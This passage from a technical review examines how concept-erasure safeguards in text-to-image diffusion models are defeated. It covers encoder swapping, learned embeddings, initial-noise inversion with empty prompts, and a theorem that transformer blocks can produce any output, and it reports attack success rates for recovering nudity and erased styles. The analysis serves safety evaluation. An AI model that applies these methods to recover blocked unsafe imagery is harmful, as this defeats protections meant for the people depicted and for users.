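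The original encoder can also be swapped back in for the edited one. Let f be the original encoder, f′ the edited one and g the unchanged generator. The protected system returns g(f′(p), z) for a prompt p and initial noise z. Someone who restores f gets g(f(p), z), which is exactly what the original system returned for every p and z. With Stable Diffusion v1.5, the same denoiser gave 16.20% with the edited encoder and 95.74% with the original.

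This argument involves no search or example pictures. It doesn't depend on how Zhang and colleagues trained f′, so it applies to SafeText and to any future method that changes only the encoder. Even an f′ that never returned a dangerous vector would be just as easy to remove. The attacker needs only copies of f and g and a way to connect them. Stable Diffusion's original encoder is public, so anyone who can download the protected model can get the original encoder too.

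A developer could try to make the old encoder incompatible, for example by multiplying the edited encoder's output by an invertible matrix M and the denoiser's key and value matrices by the inverse of M. The pictures would stay the same, but the old encoder would no longer work with the new denoiser. However, this changes the generator, not only the text encoder. An attacker who has the old denoiser could also compare its matrices with the new ones, work out M, and apply it to the old encoder's output.

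The argument doesn't apply to a hosted service, where the operator runs the encoder and users cannot replace it. The quality of f′ matters a great deal there.

### A learned word that passes through the edited encoder

An attacker can also keep the edited encoder f′ and give it a word embedding learned by textual inversion. If this brings the concept back, f′ itself has produced vectors that make the denoiser draw the concept. This attack is therefore a better test of AdvUnlearn's training than swapping the encoder.

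Zhang and colleagues ran this attack on their own method. It succeeded 39.44% of the time for nudity, nearly twice as often as their prompt attack. For Van Gogh's style, the success rate rose from 2% to 28%, and for the four kinds of object it was between 24% and 48%. They attribute the difference to the larger search space. They also note that textual inversion can represent things a model never saw in training, which raises the same doubt that Pham and colleagues examined with their digit model.

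*TINA* introduces an attack on the initial noise and compares eight erasure methods under both kinds of text-side attack. Its nudity figures come from 142 prompts.

| Method | Prompt attack | Learned embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | 97.89% | 54.93% |
| MACE | 81.69% | 50.00% |
| UCE | 78.87% | 49.30% |
| ESD | 76.05% | 74.65% |
| RECE | 63.38% | 66.90% |
| STEREO | 25.35% | 16.90% |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.24% | 76.76% |
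| SalUn | 13.38% | 2.82% |

AdvUnlearn is the only method here that edits the text encoder, and it shows the largest gap in success rate between the two attacks. The prompt attack succeeded on 33 of the 142 prompts, and the learned embedding succeeded on 109. SalUn and STEREO, which edit the denoiser, resisted both attacks fairly well. These results suggest, but don't establish, that edits to the denoiser survive attacks on embeddings and edits to the encoder don't.

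The other rows contradict the first half of that conclusion. ESD edits the denoiser too, and the learned embedding succeeded against it 74.65% of the time, almost as often as against AdvUnlearn. RECE did only a little better. SalUn's resistance also disappeared when the erased concept was the tench, a kind of fish, and the learned embedding succeeded 58% of the time.

SalUn and STEREO differ from AdvUnlearn in more than the part of the model they edit. SalUn damages ordinary pictures more, with an FID of 33.62 in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and some of its resistance may come from that damage. STEREO trains against learned words, an attack similar to this one. AdvUnlearn also trains against soft prompts, but its search is short and always keeps the concept's name in the prompt.

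A cleaner experiment would train the text encoder and the denoiser with the same method, then run the embedding attack on each. Zhang and colleagues applied AdvUnlearn to both but reported the embedding attack only for the text encoder. Because the comparison includes only one encoder-based method, it can't separate the effect of editing the encoder from the effect of the training method.

The two papers also report different figures for nominally the same attack on AdvUnlearn, 39.44% in one and 76.76% in the other. *TINA* learned its embedding from pictures for the same 142 prompts it used for testing, which may have helped the attack. Even so, the lower figure was not an upper bound, and a developer who relied on it would have underestimated the risk by about half.

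The results do support the narrower conclusion that resistance to prompts is weak evidence of resistance to embeddings, even when the training included a search over embeddings. The pattern holds for artistic style, where *TINA* reports success rates against AdvUnlearn of 2% for the prompt attack and 44% for the learned embedding. An attacker who can write word embeddings can still reach the unsafe set through the edited encoder.

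### Removing unsafe directions from an embedding

Some input blocks edit the encoder's output without changing its weights. A common approach starts from a list of unsafe terms, finds the main directions in which their embeddings lie, and removes those directions from every prompt's embedding. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, an embedding e becomes e − UUᵀe, which has no component along any of the removed directions.

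If unsafe content occupied a small region of its own in the text encoder's embedding space, a developer could remove it once and leave everything else intact. Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, tested this idea on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4. They collected 30 terms for each of seven categories, including violence, hate and self-harm, and examined one 768-number embedding per term.

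They measured how spread out the terms are with the effective rank. Suppose a share w₁ of the total squared length of the embeddings lies along the main direction, a share w₂ along the next, and so on. The effective rank is

exp(−Σ wⱼ log wⱼ).

The score equals 1 if everything lies along one direction and k if it is spread evenly over k directions. Single categories scored about 22, and all seven together scored 187.47. Park and colleagues infer that a developer would have to remove many directions to cover the unsafe terms.

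The effective rank is less striking than it seems. There were only 210 terms, and Park and colleagues subtracted the terms' average, so the rank could not have exceeded 209. A varied list of 210 harmless terms would probably have a high effective rank too.

Their comparison between categories is better evidence. On a scale where 1 means that two categories occupy the same directions, pairs of unsafe categories averaged 0.028. Pairs of unrelated harmless topics averaged 0.021, and groups of dog breeds, which are related, averaged 0.076. In this encoder, then, unsafe categories such as hate and self-harm have little more in common than unrelated topics do. Park and colleagues also computed directions from six categories and checked how well they covered the seventh. Coverage of the unseen category stayed far below that of the other six, and using more directions did not close the gap.

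Removing more directions also affects permitted requests. Park and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate unsafe terms from ordinary ones, and it recognized 94.5% of unsafe terms it had not seen. It wrongly flagged 3.4% of ordinary terms, but 27.0% of allowed terms from subjects such as emergency medicine, combat sports and military history. Some of these errors were unavoidable because "bleeding" and "skinning" are on both the unsafe and allowed lists, and a single word often isn't enough to tell whether a request is safe.

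When Park and colleagues removed the unsafe directions, these allowed terms also lost more of their original meaning than ordinary terms did, and the damage grew with the number of directions removed. They call this a trade-off between coverage and selectivity, because removing only a few directions misses much unsafe content and removing many distorts legitimate requests.

Coverage is the harder requirement for a guarantee. Covering every term on a list does not guarantee safety for prompts or vectors that nobody listed. A developer could make coverage complete by removing all 768 directions, but then every prompt would have the same embedding.

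Park and colleagues' own safeguard, CALM, makes smaller edits that depend on the prompt. It pairs each unsafe term with a harmless counterpart and compares the prompt with both. If the prompt is closer to the unsafe side, CALM selects up to three relevant categories and moves the unsafe parts of the embedding just far enough toward the harmless side. It also corrects the denoiser's predictions during the early steps, so it is not purely an input block.

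The edits to the text seem to provide most of the protection. In a small test with 30 prompts per trial, attacks succeeded 6.7% of the time against the full method, 10.0% without the correction during denoising and 28.9% without the edits to the text. Removing a fixed set of directions instead gave an attack success rate of 45.6%. On a larger collection of adversarial prompts, CALM reduced the success rate from 96.2% to 18.2% with almost no change in FID. Park and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know CALM's word pairs and thresholds remain a challenge.

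### A theorem about subtracting a concept

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, offer something that AdvUnlearn and CALM do not, a theorem that limits how often the erased concept appears. Their method subtracts a concept from the encoder's output before the denoiser sees it. As before, let c = f(p) be the vectors for the whole prompt, and let d be the difference between the encoder's output for the concept's name and its output for an empty prompt. The method replaces c with

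c′ = c − ŝd,

where ŝ is an estimate between 0 and 1 of how strongly the concept is present. It comes from the cosine of the angle between c and d, passed through an S-shaped curve. If ŝ is below 0.5, the method leaves c unchanged.

Now let P(c) be the probability, over the random initial noise, that the picture generated from c shows the concept. The theorem rests on three stated assumptions:

- **Separability.** With probability at least 1 − δ, the cosine is above a threshold by some margin if the prompt contains the concept, and below it by the same margin if not. The estimate ŝ then differs by at most a small number η from the true value s, which is 1 or 0.
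- **Linearity.** Subtracting the concept gives nearly the same vectors as rewriting the prompt without it. If p₀ is the rewritten prompt, the distance between c − sd and f(p₀) is at most ξ.
- **Smoothness.** Small changes to the vectors have limited effects on the picture. For nearby vectors c₁ and c₂, the difference between P(c₁) and P(c₂) is at most L‖c₁ − c₂‖, for some constant L.

According to the theorem, if L(ξ + η‖d‖) is below a chosen safety level, then P(c′) is at most that level plus a term of order δ. By linearity and separability, c′ is within ξ + η‖d‖ of f(p₀), so by smoothness P(c′) exceeds P(f(p₀)) by at most L(ξ + η‖d‖). The proof then sets P(f(p₀)) to zero because the rewritten prompt does not contain the concept.

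That last step is a fourth assumption, and Xiong and colleagues' own examples contradict it. They tried to erase trees from pictures with the prompt "a road". The prompt does not mention trees, so there was nothing to subtract, but the model drew trees anyway because it associates them with roads. What the argument actually proves is

P(c′) ≤ P(f(p₀)) + L(ξ + η‖d‖), plus the term of order δ.

The first term on the right is how often the concept appears when nobody asks for it, and editing the words that name the concept cannot reduce that frequency.

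Xiong and colleagues address this problem with a detector that checks the finished picture and, if it finds the concept, triggers a second attempt with a stronger subtraction. On 4,703 test prompts, the number of nude images fell from 47 to 1. Because the system relies on checking outputs, it is no longer an input block. The loop also used the same nudity detector that produced the final count, so the result mainly shows that the loop removes what this detector flags.

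Even with the missing assumption added, the theorem gives no usable number unless someone measures L and ξ. Xiong and colleagues cite the method's success in experiments as support for linearity. That success shows that the error is usually small, but it doesn't limit how large the error can be in the worst case.

An attacker who can write the vectors after the subtraction avoids the method. If the attacker instead writes c before the method processes it, separability is the easiest assumption to break. It describes prompts drawn from a distribution, and Xiong and colleagues checked it with prompts they had generated from templates, but an attacker doesn't choose c at random. For Stable Diffusion v1.4, c contains about 59,000 numbers, and keeping ŝ below 0.5 imposes a single condition on them. The theorem doesn't rule out a vector that meets this condition and still produces the concept.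 The method would pass such a vector on unchanged, even if ŝ were 0.49.

Linearity fails differently, because it compares the edited vectors with those of a rewritten prompt, and vectors that an attacker has optimized may not correspond to any prompt. If they don't, there is nothing to rewrite and ξ has no meaning. An attacker cannot break smoothness while the weights stay fixed, because it is a property of the generator. But smoothness holds only for nearby vectors, and an attacker can look for a region where L is large. Even ordinary text can break the unstated fourth assumption, since a user can describe a scene in which the model tends to add the concept even though the prompt doesn't mention it.

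P is also an average over the initial noise, so a low value gives little protection against an attacker who chooses the noise.

The method resisted the attacks Xiong and colleagues tried. Without the feedback loop, 4 of 380 adversarial prompts brought back an erased object, compared with 15 for MACE, the next best method. An adapted version of UnlearnDiffAtk never succeeded. But the results for AdvUnlearn are a reason for caution. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered Van Gogh's style from it only 2% of the time, while a learned embedding did so in 28% of cases in one study and 44% in the other.

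### From a vector back to a prompt

All of these weaknesses matter less if the attacker can submit only text. SafeGuider, a safeguard that checks a prompt's embedding before the generator uses it, relies on this limit. The SafeGuider paper argues that embeddings altered in an attack cannot be turned back into valid prompts. If so, an attacker who found a dangerous embedding could not send it to a service that accepts only text.

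A text encoder with a limited prompt length has finitely many possible outputs, so almost no vector is the exact output of any prompt. But an attacker doesn't need to match an unsafe vector exactly. A prompt whose vectors lead to a similar picture is enough, and whether one exists depends on the particular encoder and generator.

Zhang and colleagues' tests of AdvUnlearn give some idea of how much restricting attackers to text hinders them. Two of the attacks, PEZ and PH2P, search for a prompt that describes a target picture and must produce one made of real tokens. For nudity, they succeeded 3.52% and 5.63% of the time, compared with 39.44% for the learned embedding, which faces no such restriction. UnlearnDiffAtk must also produce real tokens, but it succeeded 21.13% of the time. Valid prompts that get past the edited encoder therefore exist, and the better search found them several times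 as often.

UnlearnDiffAtk uses the weights of the protected model, which users of a hosted service normally don't have. *TINA* includes two attacks that reuse published prompts not fitted to the model under test, which is closer to those users' situation. Against AdvUnlearn, 17 of 1,000 prompts from one collection and 2 of 95 from the other produced nudity. Against ESD, the figures were 131 and 48.

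AdvUnlearn is clearly the better block in this setting, and an operator who keeps the weights private would have good reason to use it. But at a rate of 1.7%, a hundred such prompts would have about an 82% chance of producing at least one unsafe picture, assuming the attempts are independent.

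## Recovering erased images from the initial noise with an empty prompt

AdvUnlearn and Semantic Surgery both act on the text. An empty prompt contains no forbidden word to redirect or subtract, so the picture depends almost entirely on the initial noise. *TINA* (March 2026) exploits this by starting with a picture of the forbidden content and searching for initial noise that makes the edited model reproduce it from an empty prompt.

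### Running the sampler backwards

A common sampler, DDIM (short for Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models), draws no random numbers after the start. Let x_t be the half-finished picture with t steps left, so that x_T is the initial noise z and x_0 is the finished picture in compressed form. At each step the denoiser predicts the noise e = ε(x_t, c, t). A fixed schedule supplies a number a_t, which rises from nearly 0 at the first step to 1 at the last. The sampler first estimates the finished picture as

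x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) e) / √a_t

and then puts some of the predicted noise back for the next step:

x_{t−1} = √a_{t−1} x̂ + √(1 − a_{t−1}) e.

The right-hand side depends only on x_t, the text vectors c and the model's weights, so the same noise and text always give the same picture.

Inversion tries to recover the noise from the picture. Rearranging the two formulas gives

x_t = A_t x_{t−1} + B_t ε(x_t, c, t),

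where A_t = √(a_t / a_{t−1}) and B_t is another constant from the schedule. Someone who knows x_{t−1} can't simply calculate x_t, because the denoiser needs x_t as its input. Standard inversion gets around this by giving the denoiser x_{t−1} instead. The two are similar, so each step adds only a small error, but the errors accumulate.

For example, suppose the latents are single numbers, with A_t = 0.9, B_t = 0.5, and x_{t−1} = 1, and the denoiser returns 0.4x for any input x. The exact answer solves x = 0.9 + 0.2x, which gives 1.125. Standard inversion puts 1 into the denoiser instead and gets 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. Sampling forward again from 1.1 gives about 0.978 instead of 1. After 50 such steps in each direction, the result would be about a third of the original number.

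The exact answer is a fixed point, a number that the right-hand side returns unchanged. Putting 1.1 into the right-hand side gives 1.12, then 1.124, and so on toward 1.125. *TINA* applies the same idea to whole pictures. At each step it adjusts x_t to reduce

‖A_t x_{t−1} + B_t ε(x_t, ∅, t) − x_t‖²,

where ∅ stands for the text vectors of an empty prompt. If this error reached zero at every step, DDIM would reproduce the picture exactly.

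The empty prompt and the new search both matter. When the prompt names the erased concept, the edited denoiser interferes with the reconstruction. An empty prompt avoids this, but the errors grow faster. When ESD was used to erase the concept "tench", standard inversion with text succeeded 30% of the time, a shortened version of the new search 46%, and the full search 70%.

### Success rates without a prompt

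The attacker needs the edited model's weights, control of the initial noise and a picture of the forbidden content. In the experiments, the pictures came from the unedited Stable Diffusion v1.4. The table compares this attack's results for nudity with those of the best of five text-based attacks, which include the prompt attack and the learned embedding from the previous section.

| Method | Best text-side attack | Inverted noise, empty prompt |
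|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | 97.89% | 97.89% |
| MACE | 81.69% | 92.96% |
| UCE | 78.87% | 82.39% |
| ESD | 76.05% | 82.39% |
| STEREO | 25.35% | 80.99% |
| RECE | 66.90% | 80.28% |
| AdvUnlearn | 76.76% | 78.87% |
| SalUn | 15.49% | 71.13% |

The largest gains are against STEREO and SalUn. Against AdvUnlearn, the inverted noise succeeded on 112 of 142 pictures, only three more than the learned embedding.

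AdvUnlearn keeps the original denoiser, so its edit can affect this attack only through the vectors that the encoder returns for an empty prompt. The attack's success rate of about 79% against AdvUnlearn is therefore roughly what it should achieve against any unedited denoiser. The rates for ESD and STEREO are no lower, which suggests that their edits do little to hinder the attack.

The attacker in this case still uses the text encoder. An empty prompt is an ordinary request, and its vectors belong to C, the set that the block allows. If the system accepts any initial noise, the recovered pictures lie in R, the set of pictures reachable through the block. By contrast, replacing AdvUnlearn's encoder with the old one gave access only to pictures in W.

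For Van Gogh's style, the prompt attack succeeded more often than the inverted noise against two of eight methods, Ablating Concepts (77% vs. 74%) and SPM (88% vs. 80%). Against STEREO, the inverted noise succeeded only 44% of the time, and the failures reproduced the painting's layout without its brushwork.

This attack needs a starting picture, which limits its practical harm. It returns a close copy of that picture, whereas a learned word lets an attacker generate new pictures of the concept. The need for a starting picture also makes the result harder to interpret. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, the initial noise contains 16,384 numbers, exactly as many as the compressed picture, so it is large enough to encode the whole picture. *TINA* calls a successful reconstruction "definitive proof" that the visual knowledge persists, but most of what the model draws may come from the attacker's picture.

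### Pictures from an untrained network

The same research group tested this objection in *TINA+* (August 2026) by replacing the trained denoiser with one of the same design but with random weights. This network has learned no concepts, so every success is a false positive. For each target, the table gives the share of 50 pictures in which a classifier recognized the target after inversion.

| Search | Van Gogh's style | Taylor Swift |
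|---|---|---|
| Standard inversion | 48% | 86% |
| Original attack | 60% | 88% |
| Original attack with a noisy start | 28% | 60% |
| Constrained attack | 0% | 0% |

The original attack recovered Van Gogh's style more often from a random network (60%) than from the STEREO model (44%), so its success on STEREO is no evidence that the model retained the style.

The extreme case of a network that always predicts zero noise helps explain how an untrained network can draw Taylor Swift. The inversion formula then reduces to x_t = A_t x_{t−1}, and the steps together give x_T = √a_T x_0. The "noise" is a faint copy of the picture, which the sampler brightens step by step. A real untrained network predicts nonzero noise, but the measurements in *TINA+* point to a similar process.

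Those measurements use the squared length of x_t, which the paper calls its energy. When someone adds noise to a finished picture in the usual way, the expected energy at step t is

m_t = a_t ‖x_0‖² + (1 − a_t) D,

where D is the number of coordinates, 16,384 here. For Stable Diffusion's compressed pictures this rises toward D as the picture turns into noise. On the trained model, the energy along the recovered path rose roughly as expected. On the random network it fell, as it would for a copy that keeps getting fainter.

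The constrained attack penalizes such a shortfall. Let s_t be the standard deviation of the energy under ordinary noising, and let r_t = (‖x_t‖² − m_t) / s_t. The search then minimizes the earlier error plus a multiple of

max(0, −r_t − τ)²,

where τ is a tolerance. Energy above the expected value costs nothing. The search also skips the first few inversion steps by adding ordinary random noise to the picture directly. This noisy start alone left many false positives, and only the penalty brought them to zero.

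The penalty is deliberately weak and applies only when the noise's energy is more than ten standard deviations below its expected value. At the final step, one standard deviation is about 181, so the energy can fall about 1,800 short of the expected 16,384 without any penalty. Random draws practically never fall that far short. The penalty therefore rules out faint copies of the picture but doesn't ensure that the recovered noise resembles noise the system would draw by itself.

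The constrained attack still succeeded against the edited models. For nudity, its success rates were 86.44% for ESD, 73.73% for SalUn, 92.37% for AdvUnlearn and 97.46% for STEREO. All four are higher than before, but the percentages fit a set of 118 pictures instead of 142, so they don't show that the constrained search works better. For Van Gogh's style, the rate against STEREO was 46%, now with a false-positive rate of 0%. Against STEREO models with a celebrity erased, five text attacks never recovered any of three faces, while the constrained attack recovered them in 94%, 46% and 64% of cases. It also recovered 42 of 50 parachutes from an edited version of PixArt, an image model with a different kind of denoiser.

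*TINA+* reports the random-network control for Van Gogh's style and Taylor Swift, but not for nudity. A random network is also easy to exclude, because it can't generate recognizable images of anything. The constraint may therefore distinguish trained networks from untrained ones without showing whether a trained network has learned the concept. A better control would be a network that generates good images but was trained without examples of the concept. For Van Gogh's style, the model that Ren and colleagues trained almost entirely on photographs would come close.

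### Whether the recovered noise is unusual

A system that draws its own noise might be safe in practice if only very unlikely noise leads to the forbidden picture. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) examined this possibility in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, before either version of the attack appeared. They proposed that a model has forgotten a concept if no reasonably likely noise leads to a good picture of it.

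The researchers inverted pictures of six concepts on models edited with nine erasure methods, using each picture's caption as the prompt. For nudity, a detector found the concept in 100% of the reconstructions from every model. The reconstructions were also close copies of the originals, scoring about 34 decibels on a standard similarity measure. The researchers count 25 or more as high quality. These tests used captions, so they don't isolate the effect of the noise as cleanly as tests with an empty prompt.

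Rusanovsky and colleagues computed how probable each recovered noise array was under the Gaussian distribution from which the model normally draws. They measured how far the values for pictures of the erased concept were from those of real random draws, and divided this by the same distance for ordinary photographs. A ratio near 1 means that the noise for the erased concept is about as typical as the noise for ordinary photographs. Large ratios would indicate successful erasure, but the highest was just under 2.5, for parachutes erased with ESD. The unedited model scored 2.17 on parachutes. For nudity, the unedited model scored 1.37, ESD 1.45 and AdvUnlearn 1.39.

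EraseDiff, another erasure method, made the noise for every kind of picture less typical. Compared with the unedited model, the distance grew more than fivefold for nude pictures and almost fourteenfold for ordinary photographs. The ratio of the two distances was only 0.54 for nudity, which on its own looks like a complete failure to erase.

What "likely" means here also needs care. The negative logarithm of the probability density is

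(D/2) log 2π + ½ ‖z‖²,

which depends on the noise only through its squared length, the same quantity that *TINA+* calls energy. One could take a faint copy of a picture and scale it up to a typical length. This test would then find it perfectly ordinary, although a random draw would never look like it.

The test does detect some unusual images. Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffled them and inverted the result. The original picture had a value of 23,050, about two standard deviations below the average for random draws. The shuffled picture had a value of 23,890, about seven standard deviations above it, and its reconstruction was poor. Inversion therefore does not reproduce every arrangement of pixels equally well.

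Many different initial noise arrays can also produce the same picture. Rusanovsky and colleagues began searches from unrelated photographs and found at least ten separate noise arrays for each picture they chose. In one case, these lay about 152 units from the array found by direct inversion. Two independent random draws lie about 181 units apart, so the arrays were well separated. A list of forbidden noise arrays would therefore be unlikely to cover them all.

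These results don't measure how often forbidden content appears when the system draws the noise itself. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ordinary prompts and random noise, without any search. In 4,000 pictures from models edited with standard methods, the erased concept appeared nearly 1,000 times. Some prompts had seemed safe with the single seed used in a benchmark, but with other seeds the concept returned in up to 55% of the pictures.

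They attribute this to how the methods train. Each training round draws random noise, and much of that noise would not have produced the concept anyway, so those rounds do little to erase it. They therefore weight each noise array z by A(z, c) / Z(c), where A is a classifier's confidence that the current model would draw the concept from z, and Z is the average of A over random noise. This concentrates training on the noise that still produces the concept. Across four erasure methods, the weighting reduced the rate at which nudity came back by an average of 67.2%. The method makes unsafe pictures less frequent under random noise, but it doesn't bound what an attacker can generate by choosing the noise.

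### Text, embeddings and noise compared

The studies so far use different concepts and detectors. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) compared several inputs on the same edited models in *M-ErasureBench*. They erased ten object and animal concepts from Stable Diffusion v1.4 with ESD, UCE and Receler, which trains against optimized prompts. They used an object detector to check whether the concept had returned. The unedited model drew the concept 96.1% of the time when the prompt named it.

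| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that names the concept | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Optimized prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding learned on the edited model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Embedding learned on the unedited model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Noise inverted on the edited model, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Noise inverted on the unedited model, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |

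Receler's robustness to one type of input only partly carries over to others. Optimizing the prompt does not make attacks on it more successful, but learned embeddings succeed more than half the time, and inverted noise almost always succeeds.

The last row matters for an attacker who can set the noise but doesn't have the edited model's weights. Noise prepared on the public, unedited model still worked in most cases. It worked best against UCE, probably because UCE changes only how the denoiser takes in text, so the edited and unedited models should behave almost identically with an empty prompt.

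The attack was weaker when the prompt named the erased object, because the name triggers the edit and an empty prompt does not. When Weng and colleagues combined noise inverted on the edited model with the object's name, the rates fell to 57.5% for ESD and 59.7% for Receler, but only slightly, to 91.2%, for UCE.

These high rates came from standard inversion with an empty prompt, which *TINA* describes as too inaccurate to recover a concept. In its own test on the tench, another inversion method without the fixed-point search succeeded only 24% to 34% of the time. The tench test was harder, though, because a classifier had to identify one kind of fish, while a detector only has to find an airplane somewhere in the picture. Weng and colleagues ran no random-network control either. Standard inversion produced Taylor Swift's face from an untrained network 86% of the time, so their figures are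 better evidence of which pictures can be reached than of what the edited models retain.

They also propose a defense that uses cross-attention partway through denoising to find the region corresponding to the erased concept, then replaces it with fresh noise. For noise inverted on the edited model, this cut the rates to 35.1% for ESD, 54.5% for UCE and 42.2% for Receler. Like other corrections during denoising, it helps only where the operator runs the model.

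### Guarding the noise

A hosted service can prevent this attack by drawing the noise itself. It can still let users pick a seed, as Google does for Imagen, because a seed is very unlikely to produce noise close to the array an attacker needs. In 16,384 dimensions, nearly all random draws lie about 181 units from any given typical array, and two billion seeds would not be expected to include one as close as 152 units. Users could still get unsafe images by trying many ordinary seeds.

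Image editing is more dangerous because many editing tools invert the user's picture and generate a new version from the recovered noise, so the user effectively chooses the noise by choosing the picture. Checking the length of the noise array would catch a faint copy, but it would miss the arrays of ordinary length that Rusanovsky and colleagues recovered.

Once the weights are public, a guarantee would have to cover every noise array. For common architectures, a theorem in the next section implies that every picture can be generated from some noise array.

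It is harder to tell whether the edited models retain knowledge of the erased objects. *TINA+* reports that the recovered noise arrays for four erased objects showed little grouping by object, but the denoiser's internal activations formed a separate cluster for each. These clusters could reflect retained knowledge, but a simpler possible explanation is that noise encoding a picture of a church leads to different activations from noise encoding a fish. The paper doesn't report the same test on a random network or on one never trained on images of the objects.

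Another approach is to measure how easily a model relearns the concept. In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) took a few pictures of the erased content, made more by inverting them and blending the recovered noise, and trained a small add-on to the model's weights on the expanded set. The share of test prompts that led to nudity rose from 20.42% to 68.31% for ESD, but only from 7.7% to 24.65% for AdvUnlearn. It stayed at 0% for Scissorhands, though that model also drew ordinary pictures badly. Polowczyk and colleagues interpret quick recovery as a sign that the knowledge was only hidden, and slow recovery as a sign of deeper forgetting.

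AdvUnlearn is a counterexample to the second half of that interpretation. It keeps the original denoiser, which still has the concept, yet the concept returned slowly, presumably because the edited text encoder was still distorting the prompts. MACE, which does edit the denoiser, reached the same 24.65%. Relearning speed therefore can't be used to determine whether a denoiser has lost a concept or still has it but is paired with a text encoder that no longer encodes prompts for it correctly.

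## The theorem that common architectures can produce any output

The *TINA* search found suitable initial noise for most of the forbidden pictures, but not all. When such a search fails, either no suitable noise exists or the search missed it. In 2025 the computer scientists Jiang and Haghtalab settled this question for several standard neural network architectures by proving that they have at least one input for every output.

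Mathematicians call such a function surjective. Doubling is surjective on the real numbers because any target y comes from the input y/2, but squaring is not, because no real number squares to −1. If a generator is surjective and an attacker can write any input, W contains every possible output, including the whole unsafe set.

### Two uses of "almost"

Jiang and Haghtalab state many of their results for networks that are "almost always surjective". They need the qualification because a layer that multiplies its input by a square matrix V can produce every output only if V has an inverse, in which case the input V⁻¹y produces the target y. If V has no inverse, the outputs are restricted to a lower-dimensional subspace. For example, if V contains only zeros, the layer always returns zero.

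Matrices without an inverse have zero volume in the space of all matrices, just as a line has zero area in a plane, so drawing the entries of V at random will practically never produce one. A family of networks is called almost always surjective if, for all weights except a set of zero volume, the network can produce every output except perhaps a set of zero volume.

Trained weights are not random draws, and a developer could choose exceptional weights to try to make some outputs impossible. The main theorem would still apply, because it holds for all finite weights.

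### Layer normalization and the residual connection

The main theorem depends on two features that nearly all modern transformers share. The first is layer normalization, which rescales a vector before the network processes it further. If x contains d numbers with mean m and variance s²,

LN(x) = γ (x − m) / √(s² + κ) + β,

where κ is a tiny positive constant. Training sets the vectors γ and β, which the layer multiplies and adds number by number.

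If we ignore κ, γ and β, LN maps the vector (3, 1), which has mean 2 and variance 1, to (1, −1). It also maps (300, 100) to (1, −1). For any input, the normalized vector has a length of at most √d, so LN(x) stays inside a ball of fixed size.

The second feature is the residual connection, which adds a block's input to whatever the block computes:

g(x) = x + h(LN(x)).

Here h stands for the rest of the block's computation, often called the branch. The block adds the branch's output to x as a correction. Engineers use this arrangement because it makes deep networks easier to train.

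### Why every output has an input

The theorem says that g is surjective whenever h is continuous, meaning that h has no sudden jumps. The proof is short.

Since LN(x) stays inside a fixed ball and h is continuous, there is a number M such that the correction satisfies ‖h(LN(x))‖ ≤ M for every x.

Now choose any target y. The task is to find an x with x + h(LN(x)) = y, which is the same as x = y − h(LN(x)). Define

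F(x) = y − h(LN(x)).

An input x produces y exactly when F(x) = x, in other words when x is a fixed point of F.

The length of F(x) is never more than ‖y‖ + M, so F maps the closed ball of radius ‖y‖ + M + 1 around zero into itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that any continuous function from a closed ball into itself has a fixed point, so F has a fixed point x*. Then x* = y − h(LN(x*)), so g(x*) = y.

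Without the constant κ, the formula would divide by zero for a vector whose entries are all equal, and F would not be continuous there. The proof requires only that normalization be continuous and bounded, so it also covers the common alternatives RMSNorm and GroupNorm.

If every block can produce any output, so can a network that stacks them. Some input to the last block gives the target output, some input to the block before it gives that input, and so on back to the first block.

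Safety training and concept erasure change the weights inside h, but h remains continuous, so neither can make an output unreachable for someone who can supply any x. The proof also shows that x* is at most a distance M from the target y, because the two differ only by the correction. For a single block, the attacker therefore supplies an input close to the desired output, and the network adjusts it by a limited amount.

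### An example with single numbers

Layer normalization does nothing useful to a single number, since subtracting the mean always leaves zero. The function tanh can stand in for the bounded branch, because it rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and never passes either limit. This is an analogy, not a model of a real network. Let

g(x) = x − 3 tanh(x).

The correction is never larger than 3. For the target 10, the function from the proof is F(x) = 10 + 3 tanh(x) and the radius is 10 + 3 + 1 = 14. F maps the interval from −14 to 14 into the interval 7 to 13. F(x) is greater than x at the left end and less than x at the right end, so F(x) must equal x somewhere in between. That happens near x = 13, where tanh(x) is almost exactly 1 and g(x) is about 13 − 3 = 10.

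Surjectivity requires at least one input for each output and allows any number. For example, the output 0 comes from x = 0, x ≈ 2.98 and x ≈ −2.98.

Now suppose the system restricts x to [−1, 1]. Over this interval g falls from about 1.285 to about −1.285, so no search can find an input that produces the target 10. This is consistent with the theorem, which needed an interval reaching as far as 14. The theorem doesn't cover a system whose inputs are limited in this way, so a developer has to compute what the remaining inputs can produce.

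### Components that fall short on their own

Jiang and Haghtalab prove that attention, a learned part of the transformer, is not almost always surjective without the residual connection.

A small case shows why. Let every vector be a single number, let the layer average its inputs directly, and let the score between two numbers be minus their product. If the first number is 0, the first output is also 0. For a second number a, the layer averages 0 and a with weights in the ratio 1 to e^(−a²). The second output is therefore

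a / (e^(a²) + 1),

which never exceeds about 0.28. A larger output would need a larger a, but the weight on a then shrinks much faster than a grows. Small changes to the layer's weights don't remove the limit, so the exceptions have positive volume.

Some two-layer networks that use ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, also can't produce every output. Each output is a weighted sum of numbers that are never negative, plus a constant. If all the weights for one output are positive, that output can't fall below its constant. The output also has a lower limit with GELU, a smoother function that dips only slightly below zero.

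The proof shows that exceptions occupy some volume, but doesn't show that they are common. In a layer with 3,072 hidden units and random signs, the chance that all the weights for a given output are positive is 1 in 2^3072. Checking a particular network can also be hard. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), deciding whether a ReLU network is surjective is NP-hard even with two inputs, so no known method is fast in every case.

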